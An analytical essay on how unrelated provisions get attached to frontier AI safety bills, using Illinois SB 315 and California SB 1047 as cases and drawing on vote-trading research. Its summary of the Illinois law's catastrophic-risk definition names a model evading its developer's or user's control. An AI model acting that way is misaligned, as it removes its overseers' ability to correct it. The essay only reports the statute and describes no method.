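# Policy creep in AI safety legislation: provisions added to win votes, and why developers object

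## What a frontier AI bill contains and how provisions are attached to it

Frontier AI bills regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models, to lower the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, Illinois followed in 2026, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions. Legislators often add provisions on other matters to these bills, from child protection to public computing, sometimes to win votes. Developers, safety groups and legislators disagree about how these additions affect the safety rules.

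In February 2026, for example, Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which combined catastrophic-risk rules for the largest AI developers with child-protection rules for popular chatbots. The chatbot rules applied to much smaller companies, with yearly revenue of $25 million or more. In May, Edly-Allen moved her support to SB 315, which covered only catastrophic risk. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that she attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from negotiations. SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and became law in July.

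### What "policy creep" means

Policy creep is the growth of a bill, during its passage, beyond its original purpose. The chatbot rules in SB 3261 were in the first draft, so they were not creep by this definition. They were an addition, meaning a provision that the catastrophic-risk rules could work without, regardless of when it entered the bill. Someone who looks only at a bill's amendments will miss additions that were there from the start, which can be just as burdensome as creep.

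The definition refers to a bill's purpose because its first text may be on an unrelated subject. SB 315 entered the Illinois Senate in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement was introduced*. It then sat idle for a year. In May 2026 Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced everything after the enacting clause. Very little of the resulting AI law is creep when compared with the purpose Edly-Allen gave the bill then, whereas a comparison with the original text would absurdly count the whole law as creep.

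"Policy creep" does not appear to be a settled term. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023) reviews research on policy growth under names such as "policy layering" and "policy accumulation". "Policy drift" is well established but has a different meaning. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) uses it for a policy whose outcomes change because nobody updates its rules. "Mission creep" usually describes a programme or agency that outgrows its charter, which is how Paragon Health Institute's *Mission Creep* defines it. Word Spy's *mission creep* traces the term to 1993 reporting on the US-led operation to halt clan warfare and feed the needy. "Scope creep" is probably the nearest term. The digital-rights group EFF used it for amendments to a California bill, AB 412, that widened the range of works AI developers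 would have to document.

Legislators have long used the term "rider" for a provision with little or no connection to the bill that carries it, and "Christmas tree bill" for a bill to which many members have attached riders. In a 2023 *New York Times* column, Ezra Klein used "everything-bagel liberalism" to describe the government's habit of adding other goals to a project. One of his examples was the federal subsidy for chip factories, to which officials attached child care and other goals at the risk of making the factories harder to build. Klein was criticizing sincere people for adding things they believed in. Additions to an AI bill may also come from conviction, from a trade of votes, or from both.

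### The core framework

The core framework of a frontier AI bill sets out who the bill covers, what they must do about catastrophic risk, and how the state enforces those duties. Without it, the bill would no longer address that risk. California, New York and Illinois share most of this framework, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common "regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the newest of the three and shows how the parts work together.

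Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that draws on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the computing threshold in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law with a fixed threshold can therefore come to cover more models without being amended.

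The Act also limits which harms count. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to cause a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm to one child from a chatbot falls outside this definition, so legislators who add child protection to a bill need to write separate definitions, thresholds and reports for it.

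The central duty in a frontier AI bill is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois lists ten topics that the framework must address, including the capability thresholds at which the developer will treat a model as dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the security of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks from models used only inside the company. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. The developer decides how to address them, and the framework gets its legal force from a later clause that makes it a punishable violation for developers not to follow their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's version: companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so they design the practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The weakness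 of this approach is that a vaguely worded framework is hard to violate.

Incident reports give the state information that companies might prefer to keep private. An Illinois developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California ordinarily allows 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The 72-hour period for Illinois is in the final text of SB 315. CSIS instead gives 15 days, which was the period in SB 3261. Such mistakes are common when several bills with similar names move at once, and the only way to resolve them is to check the enrolled text, the version both chambers passed.

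Whistleblower protection covers incidents a company fails to report. Illinois forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they disclose a danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It is debatable whether whistleblower protection is a core provision. Crowell & Moring list it among the duties in all three states, while CSIS found that New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act before the final version. CSIS is probably right, because it traces the clause through successive versions of the bill. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names only transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the three laws.

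Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue under the Illinois Act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. With penalties this low, publicity and the attorney general's attention may do more than the fines to make companies comply, and any subject added to the bill competes for that attention.

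### Where the text can change

Between the first draft and the governor's signature, a bill's sponsor needs things from several people who can withhold them. During drafting, the sponsor needs public support. Moore reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hired lobbyists in the Illinois capital and took part in talks before the new text of SB 315 appeared. Companies can also write the first draft themselves. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill to lawmakers in October 2026.

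A policy committee, which judges a bill on its substance, can vote the bill down or leave it unheard, so sponsors tend to accept the changes its chair asks for and offer them as their own amendments. California's SB 53 went through two such committees in July 2025. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists a 12–0 vote, a set of author's amendments a week later, and then a 9–0 vote on a text the committee had amended again. That month, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, proposed new transparency requirements for frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Senate had already sent the bill to the Assembly, which shows that a first chamber's vote can be a poor guide to the final law.

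An appropriations committee reviews what a bill will cost the state. In California, these committees place expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decide on them in one batch, where a bill can die or have provisions cut. Provisions that need public money, such as CalCompute, the public computing cluster in SB 53, are at far more risk there than duties that private companies pay for. SB 315 requires large developers to cover the agency's cost of running the law. LegiScan's history of that bill shows no action by an appropriations committee.

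Any member can propose an amendment on the floor, though the majority's leaders largely decide which ones come to a vote. A single member's demand matters when the vote is close. The Illinois vote on SB 315 was not close. Edly-Allen herself proposed all four floor amendments, and the Senate adopted them on May 21, the day it passed the bill. She had filed the fourth that same day.

The second chamber can amend the bill again, and then the first must agree to the changes. Late in a session, another amendment threatens the bill's passage because there may be no time left for another vote. The Illinois House received SB 315 ten days before its end-of-May deadline and passed it without amendment.

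The governor acts last, with powers that differ by state. California's governor can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot rewrite it, so a veto message, like the one on SB 1047 in 2024, serves as a list of what the governor wants in the next bill. Illinois's governor can return a bill with specific recommendations for change. New York's governor can make approval conditional on a second bill that amends the first. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, approving it in December 2025 and signing the agreed amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Sponsors in New York therefore have to save some concessions for a negotiation that begins after both chambers have voted.

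### Three kinds of change

People use "creep" and "watering down" for changes that have little in common. Sometimes legislators add an unrelated subject to a bill. CalCompute is one example. SB 53's ban on local ordinances on catastrophic risk is arguably another, and MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* lists it under "other provisions". Such additions can leave the safety duties unchanged, but they change the coalition, the cost and the number of people with a reason to object.

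Legislators may instead add a safety duty that serves the bill's original purpose. The main example is the third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer keeps its commitments. According to CSIS, legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, after advocates had failed to secure it in either earlier law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A developer may object to an audit on grounds of cost or secrecy, but the requirement isn't policy creep, because it strengthens the bill's core safety provisions without extending the bill to other subjects.

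Changes to a bill can also weaken a safety duty, which is harder to see because it often happens in the definitions. SB 3261 made any theft of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, whereas SB 315 does so only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. SB 3261 also forbade large developers to use or deploy a model that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly's final text of SB 315 has no such ban. However, SB 315 shortened the reporting period and raised the penalty for repeat violations. Illinois therefore weakened some safety rules and strengthened others, so the usual summary, that it dropped child protection and kept the safety rules, is only roughly true. Moore did not report whose red lines led to which change.

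A label also depends on who applies it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that when a bipartisan federal bill proposed audits by licensed verification organisations, safety groups favoured the measure, while the trade group NetChoice attacked an "aggressive auditing regime" that could put trade secrets at risk. Child protection divides people in the same way. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, a critical survey of state AI laws, argues that states combine child protection with frontier rules partly to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation. The short title of SB 3261 names both purposes, and for a legislator whose voters worry about chatbots and teenagers, child protection may be the reason to have a bill at all. "Core" here means core to catastrophic risk, and does not imply that catastrophic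 risk deserves a law more than other problems do.

### Rules that limit additions

Most state constitutions limit a bill to one subject. California's requires a statute to have a single subject and to state it in the title. The courts read this generously, allowing provisions that are reasonably germane to one another and to a common purpose, so SB 53 could combine transparency duties, a computing cluster and whistleblower protection. But in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the state's supreme court held that a bill changing a long list of programmes to match the budget broke the rule, because "fiscal affairs" was too broad to be one subject.

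Illinois judges also give legislators the benefit of the doubt and look for a natural and logical connection between a bill's parts, but the consequence of failing is harsher. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an entire act that had begun as eight pages on prisoners repaying the cost of their imprisonment and grown to more than 200, including a sex-offender notification law and a fee on fuel. The state's lawyers argued that the common subject was "public safety", which the court found too broad. A bill joining chatbot rules to catastrophic-risk rules would probably survive, since both concern the safety of AI systems. A drafter who added tax credits for data centres would risk the whole act, and a severability clause, which asks courts to keep the rest of a law when one part falls, probably wouldn't save it.

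Neither constitution's single-subject clause stops a sponsor from replacing a bill's entire contents, as Edly-Allen did, because the courts look at what the finished act contains. California voters addressed part of this problem in 2016 by requiring a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, which gives opponents time to read an addition but doesn't prevent it.

Congress has no single-subject rule. The House of Representatives has a germaneness rule, which bars amendments on a different subject from the one under consideration, and the chair applies it much more strictly than courts apply state single-subject clauses. Under House precedents, two specific proposals are not germane to each other merely because they belong to the same general class, so an amendment on children's chatbots could fail against a bill on frontier models even though both concern AI. But a member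 has to raise the objection, and the Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, can waive the rule when it sets the terms of debate. The rule also applies only to amendments, so a sponsor can put any mixture of subjects into the bill as introduced. The Senate has no general germaneness rule, so unrelated provisions enter most easily there, above all through must-pass bills such as the annual defence bill, which members cannot easily vote down over one clause they dislike.

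## Telling the core from the additions: California's SB 1047

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Both chambers passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Besides imposing safety duties on developers, the bill provided for a public computing cluster, set a rule on prices and required cloud companies to check their customers. Anthropic, one of the developers with the most at stake, argued that provisions outside the safety core had caused much of the opposition. Whether that is right depends on what counts as core, which Anthropic and Wiener defined differently.

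### Four questions to ask of a provision

1. Does it address the same risk as the rest of the bill?
2. Does it bind the same companies?
3. Would the core framework work without it?
4. Who asked for it, and when?

The third question determines whether a provision is an addition. The first shows whether an addition serves the bill's purpose, as an audit requirement does, or introduces another subject. The second shows who gains a reason to lobby. For example, a duty on cloud companies gives them a stake in a bill that would otherwise regulate only AI developers.

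The fourth question concerns motive and is the easiest to answer badly. A provision may be in the first draft to attract an ally, or be added late because a committee thought the bill too weak, so motive can't be determined from dates. The evidence to look for is a statement by someone who took part.

Comparing versions at least shows when provisions were added. The tracking site Plural Policy (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The first is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), from February 7, and the last is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), from September 3. But a comparison that starts with the first text will date several provisions five months too late, because they had already appeared in SB 294, an "intent bill" that Wiener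 published in September 2023 to set out ideas for comment. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* lists the contents of that earlier bill.

| Part of SB 1047 | Same risk? | Same companies? | Could the core work without it? | Earliest appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol and shutdown capability | Yes | Yes | No | Safety plans in SB 294, shutdown in SB 1047's first text |
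| Third-party audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, with weaker checks | Optional in the first text, compulsory after June 2024 |
| State body for frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if another office does its work | An unnamed reviewing body in SB 294 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | At first; later contractors too | Yes, but the state would hear of fewer violations | First text |
| Customer checks | Yes | No: operators of computing clusters | Yes | SB 294 |
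| Published prices | No | Developers and cluster operators | Yes | First text |
| CalCompute | In part | Binds no company | Yes | SB 294 |

### The safety duties and their enforcement

The first version of the bill required a developer to decide, before training a very large model, whether it could reasonably rule out any "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule this out had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Any other developer had to secure the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and not train the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Without these duties, the bill would have done nothing about catastrophic risk.

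Legislators rewrote the duties several times. Wiener's amendments of June 5 limited the bill to models whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the lighter treatment for models that a developer had judged safe. These amendments changed the core of the bill, so it makes little sense to call them creep.

SB 1047's audit requirement became stricter in stages. Under the first text, developers had to conduct audits "including through third parties as appropriate", which let them decide whether to use an outside auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed making outside audits compulsory from 2028, among amendments that it said would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The final text required one every year from 2026. Since the committee said it wanted a stronger bill, it probably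 did not propose the requirement to win votes, so the requirement, like the one in Illinois, was a late addition but not policy creep.

The proposed state body is harder to classify. The bill's first version would have created a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology, funded by developer fees, to review developers' certifications, write safety standards, accredit auditors and publish anonymised incident reports. Developers would have had to follow its guidance. Much of this work was enforcement, which belongs to the core, but it didn't require a separate agency, as the legislature showed in August when it removed the division from the bill and gave some of its work to an existing agency.

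Whistleblower protection started close to the bill's core and then expanded. At first it covered a developer's employees who reported violations to the attorney general. By July, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), contractors and subcontractors also had to allow such reports, and employees could also go to the Labor Commissioner. The final text protected warnings about any AI model that an employee reasonably believed to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even a model too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The provision still addressed the same risk, but many more businesses now had a reason to read the bill.

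### Customer checks, prices and CalCompute

The customer checks applied to anyone who ran a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the 10^26 operations that brought a model within the bill, so the threshold covered the right machines. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down. The checks would have helped the state find a developer it did not know about. They add much less where the developers are a handful of famous companies, so the core can do without them.

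The price rule fails the test most clearly. The bill required developers selling access to a covered model, and operators of computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule and avoid unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in pricing. A published price would probably not make a biological attack less likely, and the bill's supporters did not argue that it would. Their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, presents the rule as a way to promote competition. By June, an amendment had added an exception allowing cluster operators to give cheap or free access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

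Wiener's office traced the idea of CalCompute to Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud, and SB 294 would have housed the cluster in California's public universities. CalCompute had some connection with safety, since the first text of SB 1047 made research into deploying large models safely its "primary focus". The same sentence also listed "fostering equitable innovation", which dominated the publicity. Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) put the cluster in the headline and the safety rules further down. The group's director, Teri Olle, complained that a few corporations controlled the market.

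That organisation was one of the bill's three official sponsors, which in California are outside groups that back a bill, not the legislator who is its author. The others were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Wiener may have included CalCompute and the price rule to bring in a partner whose interest was economic power, but neither he nor the sponsors appear to have said so, and CalCompute was already in the 2023 proposal with its own stated purpose. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) also noticed the cluster, naming it in its two-sentence digest of the bill in April.

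CalCompute also committed the state to less than it appeared to. In every version of SB 1047, the section would take effect only if a later budget funded it. The final version narrowed it further, to a consortium that would write a plan for the public cluster and report by January 2026, so legislators who voted for the bill to get a cluster would not have got one from it even if the section was funded.

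On a strict reading, SB 1047 shows very little policy creep. Between February and August, the provisions on audits, whistleblowers and a supervisory board for the state body grew, all of which concern catastrophic risk. The provisions on other subjects were already in the first version and shrank over the same period.

### What Anthropic wanted changed

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It described the bill's "safety core" as the idea that frontier companies should have a safety plan, the public should get honest information about the plan, and companies should have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic attributed the broad opposition "in large part" to provisions that were not essential to this core and in some cases were unrelated to it.

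Anthropic objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The bill set standards for safety protocols and let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought the field was too young for this. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong things.

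Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would write and publish their own protocols. Before a catastrophe, the state would act only if a developer had no protocol, ignored the one it had or lied about it, or if catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic wanted the Frontier Model Division abolished because it would have no standards to write and so nothing to do.

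These are objections to the core framework. Anthropic could call them objections to extras only because its definition of the core left out most of the enforcement. Its case still deserves consideration, since a bad safety standard can waste effort that a company would have put to better use. But liability comes only after people have died, and a company facing claims from a mass-casualty attack may not have the money to pay them. Reasonable people weigh these points differently, but their dispute is about how to regulate catastrophic risk, and removing riders would not have resolved it.

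Anthropic's objections to the additions were shorter. It called the price rule unrelated to catastrophic risk and warned of unintended effects on the market. It wanted the customer checks removed because, it said, they duplicated existing federal requirements. The nearest federal rule, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, was then still a Commerce Department proposal, so the overlap was probably smaller than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic accepted whistleblower protection in principle but feared that the broad wording would lead to leaks of intellectual property, and that the clause on contractors would cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. It did not mention CalCompute in the letter.

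The letter lists fifteen requested changes, six major and nine minor. Four concern additions: the price rule, the customer checks and two limits on whistleblower protection. The other eleven concern the core, if the division's powers count as enforcement.

### What the August amendments changed

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill and passed it 11–3 on August 15. Pluribus News' *AI 'doomsday' bill survives crucial Calif. test* described the amendments as designed to calm industry critics. Wiener said they addressed Anthropic's "core concerns" but did not include everything it had requested, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The final text does address Anthropic's main requests.

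| Anthropic's request | Aimed at | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Core | Largely: most penalties for safety violations require harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general can still seek injunctions |
| Count a protocol's quality when judging "reasonable care" | Core | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Core | Yes, though a nine-member board and the Government Operations Agency keep some powers |
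| Publish a redacted protocol | Core | Yes |
| Drop perjury | Core | Yes |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only above a cost of at least $10 million | Core | Yes, in substance |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Core | No, still 72 hours |
| Delete the catch-all category of "critical harm" | Core | No |
| Delete the price rule | Addition | Yes |
| Delete the customer checks | Addition | No |
| Narrow the subjects of whistleblower protection | Addition | No |
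| Leave out contractors | Addition | No |

Wiener and the committee conceded more on the core of SB 1047 than on the additions. They granted only one of Anthropic's four requests about additions, but they softened the central duty. The July text required testing that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, whereas the final text required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law that is probably easier to meet. If the core was weakened that summer, it was because Wiener negotiated over it directly.

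The final bill still had strong requirements and penalties. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm was 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. For later violations, the maximum was 30 percent. Illinois's 2026 law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

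Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill on August 21. Anthropic (2024) placed it "halfway" between the original and the company's own version, and believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company saw most value in requiring developers to adopt safety protocols and be truthful about them, and in tying their liability to the quality of those protocols. This fell short of an endorsement, but it was a real change from July, when Anthropic had said it would not support the bill as it stood.

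Several of Anthropic's remaining concerns were again about the core. The Government Operations Agency could issue binding rules for auditors, who would judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic feared that this would indirectly bring back prescriptive standards. It also thought the power to seek injunctions was too broad. It listed the surviving additions and the 72-hour deadline last, under "miscellaneous other issues". Anthropic expected the resulting burdens to be manageable if officials used the law with restraint and not for unrelated goals.

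Anthropic also argued in the letter against adding extra provisions to safety bills in general. Expert opinion on catastrophic risk is unsettled, it wrote, so it would do great damage if people came to associate such regulation with burdensome or illogical rules, and regulation should therefore be as "clean" as possible. Anthropic believed that SB 1047 had gathered so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process". The votes on the bill are a rough check on that explanation.

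### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on May 21 by 32 votes to 1, with the price rule and the Frontier Model Division still in it. The Assembly passed the trimmed version on August 28 by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported an early count of 41 to 9, but Assembly members can add their votes later in the day. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on August 29 by 30 to 9.

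Opposition in the Senate rose from one vote to nine while the bill was losing its price rule, its new agency and its perjury clause. If those provisions had been the main cause of opposition, one would expect it to have fallen. This is weak evidence, though, because the Senate first voted before much of the industry had mobilised, and by August investors, startups and OpenAI were campaigning against the bill. A bill can also keep a bad reputation after the provisions that caused it are removed, which fits Anthropic's complaint that the trimming came too late. The additions did not stop the legislature from passing the bill, but we cannot tell from the votes whether CalCompute or any other provision won support, because roll calls do not record reasons.

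Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that regulation should rest on empirical evidence and keep pace with the technology.

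All of these objections concern the core of the bill, mostly its first element, who is covered. In his message, Newsom mentions the board and the duties on providers of computing power only when describing the bill, and criticises neither. He does not mention CalCompute, audits or whistleblowers, and the price rule had already been removed. He also agreed with Wiener that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that it should not wait for a catastrophe. If the message gives his real reasons, it provides no evidence that the additions led to the veto.

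The veto message may not give Newsom's real reason, since it was a public justification and he was under heavy pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, refused to believe that the governor thought the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and suggested that he had made a political calculation after intense lobbying. Earlier that month Newsom had told a software conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. He then sought advice on new rules from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and the founder of an AI startup, as Fortune (2024) reported. But if the real reason was the industry's fear of the bill, the core provisions (the duty of care, the penalties and the power to stop a release) are again the most likely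 cause of that fear. A published price list or a plan for a public cluster seems unlikely to have provoked a campaign on that scale.

Following Newsom's veto message literally would also have produced the policy creep that SB 1047 had mostly avoided. A bill that dealt with sensitive data and critical decisions would have had to add subjects such as privacy and discrimination, and cover many more companies.

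Wiener did not follow it literally. His next bill, SB 53, again selected models by computing power. It also included a consortium to plan CalCompute, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, which makes it hard to argue that CalCompute had been the obstacle. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it blamed the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", a complaint about how the safety duties were designed. But SB 53 left out the customer checks, so its passage doesn't prove that every addition to SB 1047 was harmless.

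## Estimating whether an addition is worth its votes

The roll calls on SB 1047 don't show whether CalCompute won any votes, and it is also hard to predict a provision's effect before the vote. When someone offers votes in return for a provision, the sponsor has to guess how many of those votes will come, how many others the provision will lose, and how much of the safety law will survive the bargain. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains since the 1960s, mostly in Congress. Their work explains why sponsors add provisions so readily and when doing so backfires. Simple arithmetic can then help a sponsor assess a particular bill.

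### How vote trading can leave everyone worse off

The case for vote trading is that it takes account of how strongly legislators care. In an ordinary vote, a member who mildly dislikes a bill has the same vote as one whose district depends on it. If two members each give way on the issue they care about less, both gain. According to Miller's overview of the debate, *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that such trades generally produce better results for society than voting without them. On an AI bill, a senator who cares little about safety duties but strongly supports university research might vote for the duties in return for a public computing cluster.

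Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, agreed that the traders gain but pointed out that their trade can hurt everyone else. Suppose a legislature has three members and six bills, each of which would be decided 2–1 without trading. Ann and Bob are each about to lose on a bill worth 2 to them, and each is on the winning side of the other's bill, which is worth only 1 to them. They swap votes, so each gains 2 and gives up 1. Carol was on the winning side of both bills, which were worth 2 each to her, so she loses 4. Ann and Carol then make the same kind of trade on two other bills, and Bob and Carol on the last two. Each member has gained 1 from each of two trades and lost 4 from the third, so all three are worse off by 2 than if nobody had traded.

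Refusing to trade would not have helped any one of them. If Ann had held out while Bob and Carol traded, she would have lost 4 instead of 2. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, but that when everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found the same paradox even under a unanimity rule.

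Casella and Palfrey (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Trading Votes for Votes*. They proved that if groups of any size can bargain together, a series of trades can always reach a point where no group wants to trade again and no other outcome would be better for everyone. The paradox arises when members can trade only in pairs. Their proof treats votes as ballots that one member hands to another, so nobody can break a promise, as legislators can. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a majority will like the result best.

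When a sponsor trades in pairs, settling each addition privately with one legislator, the bill's other supporters bear the drawbacks without having a say. Showing the main supporters the whole package takes longer, but they can object while the text is still easy to change.

Later trades can also reverse earlier ones. One of Casella and Palfrey's examples has five voters and two proposals that would both pass. Two of the voters trade and defeat both proposals, gaining one unit each while the other three lose five units between them. Two of the losers then trade, and both proposals pass again. Miller reviews several papers that found more generally that a majority built by trading is usually open to a better offer from someone else. A sponsor who has just reached 51 votes out of 100 should expect the bill's opponents to start making offers.

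### Why sponsors buy more votes than they need

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that a larger majority than a bill needs can be cheaper to win than a bare one if the opponent gets a last chance to break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chamber has seven members, a bill needs four votes, and the opponent will spend up to 12 to stop it. If the sponsor recruits only four members, the opponent needs to win back just one, so the sponsor must give each of the four something worth 12, for a total of 48. With five members, the opponent must win back two, so 6 each is enough, for a total of 30.

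| Members recruited | Members the opponent must win back | Cost of each member | Total cost | Total if each member also needs 4 to overcome a dislike of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 49 |

Recruiting all seven members is cheapest when they have no view on the bill. If they dislike it, each extra member costs more, and recruiting six is best. A sponsor should seek a larger majority when the opponent is willing to spend more.

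Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that the original paper's condition for when a bare majority would form was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted this and repaired the result with an extra assumption. The table doesn't depend on that condition. A more serious objection is that the two sides may not take turns. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, cite the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who asked what would stop one lobby from approaching legislators at the same time as the other.

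Fehrler and Schneider tested both versions in an experiment where people played the lobbies and a fixed rule decided how seven legislators voted. The players did buy supermajorities, and they mostly responded as predicted when the opponent had more to spend or the legislators disliked the change. But the model predicted the exact number and size of their offers poorly, and it was less accurate when both lobbies moved at once. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether a sponsor should seek spare votes than for deciding how many to seek.

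A frontier AI bill probably fits the version with turns fairly well, since it has to survive committees, two chambers and a governor, while its opponents need to win only once. SB 1047's early lead in the California Senate was large enough to absorb the later defections, but it didn't protect the bill from Newsom's veto. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48.

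### District projects and rules for everyone

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, what a sponsor gives one legislator doesn't bother the others. District projects, such as a new road in one member's constituency, come close to this. Evans (2004), in *Greasing the Wheels*, studied how leaders in Congress use such projects to build majorities for bills of general interest. One of her cases is the House Public Works and Transportation Committee, which handed out projects for this purpose. She examined how far its leaders controlled who got what, and quoted a White House aide who described a "balance of terror" in which nobody attacks anyone else's project because everyone wants one, which is close to the situation Riker and Brams warned about.

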